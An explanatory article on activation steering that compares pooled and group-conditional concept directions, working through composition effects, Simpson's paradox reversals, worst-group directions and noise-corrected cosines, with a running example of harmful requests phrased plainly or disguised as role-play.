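# Pooled and group-conditional concept directions in activation steering

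## What are pooled and group-conditional concept directions?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal activation space that represents a concept, such as truth, refusal or toxicity. Researchers use these vectors to measure how strongly a concept is present in a text and to change how strongly a model expresses it. They usually compute a single vector, called a pooled direction, from all their example texts, ignoring any groups the texts fall into. A group-conditional direction, or within-group direction, is computed from the texts of only one group, such as a single language, topic or style of prompt. The choice between them hardly matters if the model encodes the concept the same way in every group, but otherwise the pooled direction may represent the concept badly in some or all groups.

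### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, which a stack of layers then updates. The vector after a given layer is the activation at that token, written h. In mid-sized models it has several thousand entries, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the vector after a given layer as the token's initial vector (its embedding) plus the outputs of every attention block, which carries information between tokens, and every feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, up to that point. To get one vector per text, researchers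 commonly take the activation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it.

People look for directions in activation space because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network encodes human-readable concepts as directions, so that moving an activation along one of them increases or decreases the concept. Early work on word embeddings suggested this: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle.

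The weak version has plenty of support, but each piece of evidence applies to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a case where the definition mattered. Researchers tried to use a linear classifier to read the colour of each disc from the activations of a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The classifier was only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

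### Getting a direction and using it

Take the harmfulness of a request as the concept. One collects harmful requests (label y = 1) and harmless ones (y = 0), runs them through the model and records the activations. The simplest recipe for a direction is the difference in means:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation of the harmful requests and μ₀ that of the harmless ones. The other common recipe is logistic regression. It finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to the labels, where w·h is the dot product and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a probability that the request is harmful, and the direction is w. A simple classifier of this kind, which reads a concept off the activations, is a probe.

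To measure the concept in a new text, one projects the text's activation h onto the vector v. A large h·v means a lot of harmfulness. To steer, one replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layer while the model is generating. A positive α should promote the concept and a negative α should suppress it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) note in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that too large an α in either direction degrades the output, for example into incoherent text. What counts as large depends on the model. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so they scale the added vector by the length of h.

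The same vector is often used both to detect a concept and to steer the model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores most of the vectors it tests both as detectors and as steering vectors.

### Adding groups

Now suppose the requests come in two styles. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, use a dataset of this shape: some prompts ask for a thing directly, and others wrap the request in role-play, a hypothetical or some other disguise. Call the groups plain and role-play. A request for a phishing email is harmful whether the user asks for it outright or asks a character in a play to recite one, and a request for a bread recipe is harmless both ways. That makes four kinds of prompt, and a small model describes their activations:

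h = a_g + yβ_g + noise

Read aloud: the activation equals the group's offset, plus the group's direction if the concept is present, plus everything else.

- h is the activation of one prompt.
- g is the prompt's group, here plain or role-play.
- a_g is the group offset, the mean activation of that group's harmless prompts. It captures what role-play looks like to the model when nothing harmful is going on.
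- y is the concept label, 0 or 1, so it switches the next term off or on.
- β_g is the within-group direction: the mean of the group's harmful prompts minus the mean of its harmless ones.
- The noise is whatever else distinguishes one prompt from another (its length, subject and wording). It averages to zero among the prompts that share a group and a label.

This equation assumes nothing about the averages, because each group has two means, one per label, and a_g and β_g just re-express them. In statistical terms, a_g is an intercept and β_g is a slope, and the subscript g indicates that both may vary by group.

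As an invented two-dimensional example, let plain prompts have a = (0, 0) and β = (2, 0), and let role-play prompts have a = (0, 3) and β = (1, 1). Harmful role-play prompts average (0, 3) + (1, 1) = (1, 4). The pooled direction ignores g and is the mean of all harmful prompts minus the mean of all harmless ones. With equally many prompts of each of the four kinds, the harmful mean is (1.5, 2) and the harmless mean is (0, 1.5), so the pooled direction is (1.5, 0.5), which lies between the two within-group directions. With unequal numbers, the pooled direction can also include some of the offset difference between the styles, as the next section explains. Karlekar and colleagues motivate their method with a picture of this kind, in which a single direction fitted to the pooled data matches neither group's.

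Group labels can come from dataset metadata, such as a text's language or source. Practitioners can also define the groups themselves, as Karlekar and colleagues do in another experiment, where they divide sentences by whether they contain a relative clause. Or an algorithm can find the groups by clustering, as in *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method that matches each input to a cluster of activations. The grouping is therefore a choice, even though the formula may make it look fixed, and dividing the same prompts differently gives different offsets and directions.

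### Encoding, decoding and effect

So far, "the direction" has mostly meant a difference in means. The literature uses the phrase for at least three different vectors, and switching between them causes much confusion.

The encoding direction is the difference in mean activation between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. Within group g, this is β_g. The decoding direction is the weight vector of the best linear classifier, which also depends on the noise. If the noise has the same bell-shaped distribution in both classes, with covariance matrix Σ (how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹β_g. The effect direction is the direction in which a small change to the activation h most changes the model's behaviour. Formally, it is the gradient of a behaviour score, such as the log-odds of refusing, with respect to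 h.

Neuroimaging researchers encountered the difference between encoding and decoding years ago, when they used classifier weights to find which brain regions carried a signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two coordinates. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the encoding direction is (3, 0) and the second coordinate carries no information about the class. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in the second, with covariance −0.30 between them. Multiplying (3, 0) by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative second coordinate as on the first.

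It does this because noise that pushes the first coordinate up tends to push the second one down, so adding some of the second cancels part of the noise. The first coordinate alone correlates with the class label at 0.83, and the weighted sum at 0.92. But (1, 2) points about 63 degrees away from the line along which the classes differ.

Now suppose the later layers in this toy model produce a tendency to refuse that equals the activation's first coordinate minus its second. The effect direction is then (1, −1). A push of length one along the encoding direction raises refusal by 1. The same push along the decoding direction, which is the best detector, lowers refusal by about 0.45 (the change is (1 − 2)/√5).

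*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares these vectors for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. It computes each probe's activation pattern by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, a method from Haufe and colleagues for getting from decoding back to encoding. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The pattern and the difference in means had a cosine of 0.99, close to what one would expect from the algebra. The weights were also less stable than the difference in means. Among five versions of a probe, each fitted to a different part of the data, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. This variation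 is much too small to explain a cosine of 0.30, so most of the gap between the weights and the pattern must be systematic.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how the gap affects detection and steering in practice. They built a continuous family of vectors running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference in means, and compared them at equal side effects, measured as disturbance of the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best vector for detection was not the best one for steering. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the plain difference in means reached only 0.60–0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it. The best vectors for steering were nearer the difference in means. For truthfulness, a vector at the detection optimum moved the model's preference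 for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. However, Wu and colleagues found the difference in means among the best detectors on their benchmark, so it is not always a weak detector.

The difference in means is also not a safe stand-in for the effect direction. Torop and colleagues computed it for the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). In three models and across five concepts, they found vectors that detect a concept well but push behaviour the opposite way when added. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that whether the same vector both detects and steers depends on the concept. One vector did both for output format, but for hallucination the vector that steered was a mediocre detector (an area under the curve of about 0.7) and a different vector detected perfectly. The effect of an added vector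 depends on the layers after it, and labelled activations don't guarantee that those layers respond to the direction along which the class means differ.

The running example has a version of this problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request, and cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A vector that separates harmful from harmless requests may therefore measure harm well without being the best vector for steering the model towards refusal.

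Each of these vectors can differ between groups while the others stay the same. If plain and role-play prompts share the encoding direction (3, 0), but the noise is correlated for plain prompts, as in the neuroimaging example, and uncorrelated for role-play prompts, the best classifier weights are proportional to (1, 2) for plain prompts and (1, 0) for role-play prompts, although harm shifts the average activation identically in both. Disagreement between the two groups' probes is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the concept differently in each group. The effect direction can also differ between groups because later layers are not linear. Their response to a push depends on the activation before the push, which differs between groups because of the offsets a_g. Conversely, two groups may have different β_g while the later layers respond to the same push in both.

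### Why people pool

The main reason to pool is that data is limited. Wu and colleagues train on 144 examples per concept. Karlekar and colleagues have 356 training statements for toxicity, spread over eight demographic target groups, which is about 45 per group, or about 22 per label within each group if the labels are balanced. An average over 22 activations in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions is noisy, so a slightly wrong vector from all the data can easily work better than a noisy vector from the right group.

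Pooling also leaves only one vector to store, test and tune, whereas separate directions require a vector for each group and probably a separate steering strength too. A pooled direction works without a group label at run time. User prompts aren't labelled as role-play, for example, so applying a role-play direction requires a classifier to decide when to use it, and that classifier will make mistakes. CARE, a method from Karlekar and colleagues, learns a shared direction that needs no label, along with group-specific corrections for when the group is known.

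## When does a pooled direction misrepresent the groups in it?

A pooled difference in means can misrepresent its groups because it includes differences between the groups that are unrelated to the concept, or because it averages within-group directions that differ. These causes need different remedies, and a little algebra separates them.

### Splitting the pooled direction

Take the model from the previous section, h = a_g + yβ_g + noise. Let p_g = P(g | y = 1) be the share of the harmful prompts that come from group g, and let q_g = P(g | y = 0) be the share of the harmless prompts that do. The noise averages to zero, so the two class means are

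μ₁ = Σ p_g (a_g + β_g)

μ₀ = Σ q_g a_g

where the sums run over the groups. Subtracting one from the other gives

v = Σ p_g β_g + Σ (p_g − q_g) a_g

The sum over β_g averages the within-group directions, weighting each group by its share of the harmful prompts. The sum over a_g is the composition effect. The differences p_g − q_g add up to zero, so this effect depends only on the gaps between offsets. It is zero if all groups have the same offset, or if each group's share of the harmful prompts equals its share of the harmless ones. With two groups, the composition effect is (p₁ − q₁)(a₁ − a₂).

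In the running example of plain and role-play prompts, equal numbers of all four kinds gave a pooled direction of (1.5, 0.5). Suppose role-play instead makes up 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, which is plausible if the harmful prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks. The average of the slopes is then 0.2 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 1) = (1.2, 0.8), and the composition effect is 0.6 × (0, 3) = (0, 1.8), so the pooled direction is (1.2, 2.6). It lies at 65 degrees to the first axis, whereas the two within-group directions lie at 0 and 45 degrees. Most of the pooled direction is now the difference between role-play and plain prompts, so adding it to a plain request would push the activation towards role-play as well as towards harm.

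The size of the composition effect depends on where we measure each group's offset. The formula above measures it at the group's harmless prompts, but measuring it at the harmful ones, a_g + β_g, is equally valid. The slopes then get the weights q_g, and the same pooled direction splits into (1.8, 0.2) for the slopes and (−0.6, 2.4) for composition. Averaging the two splits gives (1.5, 0.5) for the slopes and (−0.3, 2.1) for composition. All three splits are correct, and they are identical when the groups share one slope.

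Demographers and economists have long dealt with the same ambiguity. The Kitagawa decomposition divides the gap between, say, two countries' death rates into a part due to different rates at each age and a part due to the populations' different age make-up. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition uses regressions to do something similar for wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that the two methods have the same objective but coincide only in special cases. Anyone who reports that some percentage of a concept direction is due to composition should therefore say which class served as the reference.

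### Reversals

The composition effect can reverse the pooled direction. Suppose two groups have the same slope, (1, 0), so the model encodes the concept identically in both. Their offsets are (0, 0) and (−4, 0), and the second group holds 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. The slopes average to (1, 0) and the composition effect is 0.8 × (−4, 0) = (−3.2, 0), so the pooled direction is (−2.2, 0), opposite to the slope of each group. Steering with it would weaken the concept in both groups, and using it as a detector would rank negatives above positives within each group.

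A test on data with the same mix of groups and labels would not reveal the problem. On the first coordinate, the positives average 1 in the first group and −3 in the second, and the negatives average 0 and −4. If the noise is small, the rule "positive if below −1.5" gets 90% of the examples right, because it identifies the second group and most of that group is positive. If the labels were balanced within each group, the rule would be right half the time. If the second group held 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, it would be right 10% of the time.

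Karlekar and colleagues found almost this pattern in real activations. The concept was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the groups were simple subjects and subjects with a relative clause. In the training data, 95% of the plural subjects had a relative clause and 95% of the singular ones did not. In GPT-2, a difference in means with a fitted threshold was 93.3% accurate on test data with the same make-up, 50.0% accurate on balanced data and 6.0% accurate on data with the association reversed. The results were the same in Gemma-2B and Ministral-3B. A classifier based only on whether the subject had a relative clause would score about 95%, 50% and 5%.

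For harmful requests, with plain and disguised prompts as the groups and the same 95% association, the drop was smaller but still serious. The score of the difference-in-means direction from Gemma-2B fell from 94.7% to 69.3% on balanced data and to 44.0% on reversed data.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's numbers, in which an effect disappears in the pooled data instead of reversing. Half of the 40 treated patients and half of the 12 untreated patients recovered. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Women recovered less often than men with or without treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. For activations, treatment corresponds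 to the concept label, sex to the group, and recovery to one coordinate of h.

The same entry describes a variant, Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the pooled data but not within any group. This may be the more worrying case for concept directions. If every β_g is zero, the mean activation within each group doesn't change with the concept, but the pooled direction is still nonzero wherever the labels are unbalanced across groups and the offsets differ. The resulting probe can look accurate on held-out data from the same source.

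A related mistake is the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) illustrated it with data from the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.118. But census divisions with a higher percentage of foreign-born people tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619 across the nine divisions.

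Robinson also showed how the levels fit together: the correlation between groups is a weighted difference of the overall correlation and the average correlation within groups. The pooled difference in means has a similar identity. Let R be the fraction of the variation in the label y that lies between groups. Then

v = (1 − R) × (slope within groups) + R × (slope between groups)

The slope between groups is the rate at which a group's average activation changes as its proportion of positives rises. In the reversal example, with as many positives as negatives overall, the groups are 10% and 90% positive and their average first coordinates are 0.1 and −3.1, so the slope between groups is −3.2/0.8 = −4. R is 0.64, so the first coordinate of v is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × (−4) = −2.2, as before. A researcher who interprets this v as the concept commits the ecological fallacy, since nearly two thirds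 of the weight is on the slope between groups. One remedy that follows from the identity is to subtract each group's own mean before comparing the classes, which keeps only the slope within groups.

The pooled direction can be better than the within-group direction when the concept influences how the data are grouped. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem with SAT scores. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score of American high-school students rose from 501 to 516, but it fell in every band of school grades from A+ to C. Grade inflation had moved the best students of each band into the one above. Comparing students within bands was misleading because the bands were partly a result of what had changed over the decade. The same problem can arise when someone groups prompts by whether the model refused them, or by clustering the activations themselves. The concept influences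 both groupings, so the within-group slopes may leave out part of it. Language or source dataset is usually a safer grouping, because the harmfulness of a request doesn't change what language it is in.

### Contamination without reversal

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the offset gap is more likely to be mostly perpendicular to the concept's axis than to lie along it. In that case, the composition effect adds an irrelevant component to the vector without cancelling the concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this effect deliberately. They took ten concepts from the AXBENCH benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their pooled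 vector was the mean of the target concept's activations minus the average of all the concepts' means.

With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. Its steering score, which combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, so the vector evidently still contained the concept and the topic component was lowering the score. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, scored 0.543. It keeps only directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples do.

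The cleanest way to remove the composition effect is to balance the labels so that every group has the same proportion of positives (p_g = q_g). The effect is then exactly zero, whatever the offsets are. The groups can differ in size, and the shared proportion need not be one half. Reweighting the examples can achieve this balance without discarding any.

Balancing requires both labels in every group. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models (2026)* describes a case where this requirement isn't met. The positive class consists of items on which a model reasons correctly, and the negative class consists of items on which it errs. On items whose right answer is "contradiction", the models succeed almost only by outputting "contradiction" and fail by outputting "entailment", so the vector between success and failure is roughly the vector between those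 two output words. Reweighting those items can't separate correctness from the output word, because the successes and failures never share an output. A vector from principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, had the same fault, and steering with it reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

Balancing also covers only the groupings that someone has thought of. A dataset balanced by language may be badly unbalanced by length or topic. Two groupings may also divide the data identically, for instance if each language comes from its own source, and then nobody can tell which grouping is responsible for an effect. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, found that such duplication is common in real tabular datasets, where between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals they detected were redundant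 with others.

Balance protects logistic probes less than it protects the difference in means. In tables of counts, balance guarantees that a pooled difference in rates lies between the groups' own differences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not guarantee this for log-odds ratios. In one example the entry cites, the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup and half as large in the pooled data. The weights of a logistic regression are log-odds ratios, so a pooled probe can have smaller weights than the probe of any single group. The direction stays the same if all the weights shrink by the same factor, but in general they can shrink by different factors, which changes it.

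### What averaging does

With balanced labels, the pooled direction is the weighted average of the slopes, Σ p_g β_g. If the slopes differ, the average may be a poor match for all of them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors (2024)* reports possible evidence of this. The researchers built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised which option, A or B, stood for the intended behaviour, so neither letter was more common among the positives. On some datasets, the vectors still worked much better when one letter stood for the behaviour than when the other did, and in some of these subsets they pushed the model the wrong way. A composition effect from the letters can't explain this, but different slopes could, as could later layers that respond differently to the same push.

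To see how much averaging costs, suppose there are G groups of equal weight, each slope has length one, and every pair of slopes has the same cosine ρ. Their mean m has squared length

|m|² = (1 + (G − 1)ρ)/G

because the G² dot products between slopes consist of G ones and G(G − 1) copies of ρ. By the same counting, the dot product of m with any one slope is also (1 + (G − 1)ρ)/G. Dividing by the length of m gives the cosine between the mean and each slope:

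cosine = √((1 + (G − 1)ρ)/G)

With ten groups and ρ = 0.2, the cosine between the pooled direction and each group's direction is √0.28, or 0.53. A push of length one along the pooled direction therefore moves the activation 0.53 along each group's direction and 0.85 at right angles to it.

| Cosine between any two groups' slopes | 2 groups | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
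| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The table shows the cosine between the pooled direction and each group's slope. Adding groups lowers this cosine, but never below √ρ. At ρ = 0.8, pooling lowers it only slightly even with a hundred groups, while at ρ = 0.2 most of the drop has happened by the tenth group. If a new group's slope had a cosine of 0.2 with each of those ten slopes, its cosine with their mean would be only 0.38, so performance on the training groups overstates how well the pooled direction would work on a new group.

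The effect on detection depends on the noise. If the noise is the same in all directions and each group's class means lie three standard deviations apart, a group's own direction has an AUROC of 0.98 within that group. Along a pooled direction that has a cosine of 0.53 with the group's own, the gap is 1.6 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.87. That may be acceptable for a research probe, but it is much worse for a monitor that has to catch rare events with few false alarms.

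Real slopes also differ in length, and a group's influence on the average is proportional to p_g times the length of β_g. A small group with a strong encoding can therefore outweigh a large group with a weak one. *How Language Models Choose Sides (2026)* found a similar imbalance in a logistic probe. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and looked for a direction representing which instruction the model follows. When they fitted one probe to all the conflicts, its weights mainly reflected those in which the activations moved furthest, and adding the probe's direction steered the other conflicts inefficiently.

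### When one direction can serve every group

So far every group has had a positive score, meaning that its slope has a positive dot product with the pooled direction. A minority group's score can be negative. Suppose the labels are balanced, and 90% of the data comes from a group with slope (1, 0) and 10% from a group with slope (−0.5, 1). The pooled direction is (0.85, 0.1), or (0.993, 0.117) after scaling to length one. The majority's score is 0.99 and the minority's is −0.38, so the pooled direction works backwards for the minority even without a composition effect. The minority would need to make up at least 29% of the data for its score to reach zero.

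However, the unit direction (0.555, 0.832) scores 0.555 on both groups, so a single direction can work for both. The pooled mean points in a different direction because it weights each group by its size.

A direction that scores positively on every group exists exactly when the convex hull of the slopes does not contain zero. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the slopes, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. For two slopes it is the line segment between their endpoints, and for three it is usually a triangle.

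One half of the proof is short. If zero is in the hull, then some weighted average of the slopes β_g is zero. For any direction w, the same weighted average of the scores w·β_g is also zero, so the scores can't all be positive.

For the other half, suppose zero lies outside the hull, and let m now be the hull's shortest vector. Every slope β_g satisfies m·β_g ≥ |m|², because otherwise moving slightly from m towards β_g would give a shorter vector still in the hull. The unit vector m/|m| therefore scores at least |m| on every group. No other unit vector w has a higher worst-group score, because m is a weighted average of the slopes, so the lowest score of w is at most w·m, which is at most |m|. The best worst-group direction is therefore m/|m|, and it guarantees a score of |m|.

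In the minority example, the shortest point on the segment from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 1) is (0.308, 0.462), with length 0.555. This point is an average of the two slopes, with weight 0.54 on the majority and 0.46 on the minority. The worst-group direction is therefore also a kind of pooled direction, but its weights depend on the geometry of the slopes rather than group sizes. In the example with equal cosines, the plain average is already the hull's shortest vector, and no single direction could do better than 0.53 on the worst of those ten groups.

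Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, proved the corresponding theorem for regression, where the coefficients vary across the data and the goal is a single set that predicts well in the worst case. In their illustration, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second ranges evenly from −4 to 6. The pooled coefficients, (1, 1), fit best on average, but their predictions have the wrong sign, on balance, when the second coefficient is below −1, which is 30% of the range. The worst-case solution is (1, 0), which uses only the coefficient that stays constant. When the groups are known, *Magging* (2014) writes the worst-case solution as a weighted combination of the groups' coefficients.

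If zero is in the hull, the worst-case solution is zero, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann take this as a warning that ordinary regression on the pooled data may mislead. For a concept direction, it would mean that no candidate scores positively on every group. This happens when two groups have opposite slopes, but it can also happen when no two do, so checking pairs is not enough. For example, three unit slopes at 120 degrees to one another surround zero. Any two of them have a direction that scores 0.5 on both, but no direction scores positively on all three.

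When a pooled mean fails on some group, a different direction might still work for all the groups. Researchers sometimes conclude from such a failure that the concept has no common direction, but to establish that they would have to look for a better one, for instance by training a probe jointly on all the groups.

The existence of a direction that scores positively on every group is also weak evidence about the model. Such a direction always exists if the slopes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, because their hull then can't contain zero. A dozen slopes estimated from noisy data in a space of 4,000 dimensions will practically always be linearly independent, even if the true slopes cancel out. To be informative, the guaranteed score |m| must be large compared with the error in the slopes and the noise in individual activations. The worst group's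 score also tends to fall as groups are added, because each new slope either leaves the hull's shortest vector unchanged or replaces it with a shorter one.

In the minority example, choosing the worst-group direction lowers the majority's score from 0.99 to 0.555 and the average over all the data from 0.86 to 0.555. This could be a good choice for a steering vector that must not backfire on speakers of some language, but a bad one for a tool that summarises a large corpus. The result also depends on how one measures the slopes. Using them at full length favours groups that encode the concept weakly, because these have the lowest scores, whereas scaling them all to length one ignores how strongly each group encodes the concept. Meinshausen and Bühlmann measure length using the covariance of the predictors, and the analogous choice for a probe would be to measure slopes in units of the noise.

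### Using one threshold for all groups

Steering only adds a vector, so the offsets drop out of these scores. A probe that classifies texts needs a threshold t, and if it has no group label at run time the same t has to work for every group. Along a direction w, each group's harmless mean must lie below t and its harmful mean above it:

w·a_g < t < w·(a_g + β_g) for every g

This condition is stronger than a positive score on every slope, because each group's harmful mean has to exceed the harmless mean of every other group as well as its own. A suitable w and t exist exactly when the convex hull of the harmful means and the convex hull of the harmless means do not intersect.

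The reversal example fails this test. On the first coordinate its positive means are 1 and −3 and its negative means are 0 and −4, so the two hulls overlap. The direction (1, 0) ranks texts perfectly within each group, but no single threshold separates positives from negatives in both. If the second group's offset moves from (−4, 0) to (−4, 3), the second coordinate indicates the group but not the concept, and including it in the direction (0.6, 0.8) cancels the offset gap. In both groups, the negatives then average 0 and the positives average 0.6, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them, but the gap between the classes shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

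A linear classifier trained on pooled groups gives less weight to a coordinate on which the groups differ, because that difference acts as noise. Suppose two equally large groups with balanced labels share the slope (1, 1), with offsets (0, 0) and (0, 4) and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Pooling the groups raises the variance of the second coordinate within each class from 1 to 5. The covariance-adjusted weights are then proportional to (1, 0.2), although the concept moves both coordinates equally in both groups. A researcher who saw these weights might wrongly conclude that the concept lies mostly in the first coordinate.

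The offsets also make the accuracies that Karlekar and colleagues report harder to interpret, because each of their single-direction probes has one fitted threshold. The difference in means for singular and plural subjects scored 50.0% on balanced data. That would happen if the vector contained only the relative clause, but it would also happen if the vector ranked subjects correctly within each sentence type and the gap between the types was larger than the gap between singular and plural. Their steering results suggest that the vector retained some of the concept in GPT-2. On balanced data, intervening with the same vector made the opposite verb form more likely than the original, with a likelihood ratio of 0.72, where values below 1 count as success. In Gemma-2B the ratio was 4.45, so the vector failed at both classification and steering. Computing the AUROC separately within each group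 would distinguish a bad direction from a bad threshold, because a group's offset shifts all of its scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

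## How can real differences between group directions be told from noise?

The calculations so far treated each group's slope as known. In practice, researchers estimate each slope from a limited number of examples, so two estimates will differ even when the true slopes are identical.

### How noise lowers the cosine

Suppose there are n matched pairs of prompts in each of two languages, and the prompts in a pair differ only in whether the request is harmful. Each pair gives one activation difference, which equals a true difference β plus noise. Suppose also that β is the same in both languages and has length 1, and that the noise variance, summed over all dimensions, is 20. Averaging the differences over n pairs reduces this variance to 20/n.

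If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the noise in one language's average is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other's. The dot product of the two averages is then about 1, and the squared length of each is about 1 + 20/n, so

cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 20/n) = n/(n + 20)

If two languages have identical underlying directions, the cosine between their estimated directions is about 0.5 with 20 pairs per language and about 0.96 with 500. A cosine of 0.5 between English and Thai directions estimated from 20 pairs each therefore doesn't show that the model encodes harm differently in the two languages.

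Two single pairs would have a cosine of only 1/21, or about 0.05. This matters because researchers often judge a concept by how well its individual activation differences agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses such a measure and points out that it depends on how researchers pair the examples, although the steering vector does not. A careless pairing adds noise to every difference, which can make the concept look incoherent without changing its direction.

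Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the corresponding formula for unpaired examples and checks it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's activations for 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Directions from two separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer, and the formula was off by at most 0.0008. Harmfulness shifts this model's activations a long way, so a few hundred prompts are plenty to estimate the direction.

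Concepts with a weaker signal need more data. For *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty against deception. Each story is paired with one that has the same setup but expresses the opposite pole. Across three models, two independent estimates of the same direction had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories per pole and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. The 8-story vectors still separated new stories fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, so good detection doesn't prove that a direction is accurate.

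The formula fits these figures closely if 10.6 replaces the 20, giving 0.43 for 8 stories and 0.92 for 128. The same value would give 0.98 for 500 stories, but the reported cosine is 0.994 to 0.995, which requires a value of about 2.8. This is probably because the 500-story samples kept each story with its partner, whereas the smaller samples drew the two poles separately. If so, keeping partners together removed about three quarters of the noise variance.

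### Correcting the cosine

One can estimate the effect of noise by splitting each group's data into random halves and computing a direction from each half. Call the halves A1 and A2 for one group, and B1 and B2 for the other. The cosine between A1 and A2 is the group's split-half reliability, which would be 1 without noise. The corrected cosine is

corrected cosine = (average cosine between an A half and a B half) / √(cos(A1, A2) × cos(B1, B2))

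The correction works because noise lengthens every estimate but, on average, doesn't change the dot products between independent estimates. The extra length lowers the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so their ratio is the cosine between the true directions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same correction for correlations between two noisy observers. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904.

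Researchers usually compare directions computed from all the data, which are less noisy than directions computed from halves. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a half-sample reliability r into a full-sample reliability of 2r/(1 + r). In the example with noise variance 20, suppose each language has 40 pairs. Directions from halves of 20 pairs have a cosine of 0.5, so the full-sample reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the full-sample English and Thai directions have a cosine of 0.30, the corrected cosine is 0.30/0.67, or 0.45. The languages do differ, but noise makes the difference look larger than it is.

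*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this reasoning to correlations, testing whether irrelevant context disturbs different models on the same questions. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the correlations between models were near zero. Noise can't explain this, because each model's pattern of disturbance had a corrected reliability of at least 0.75.

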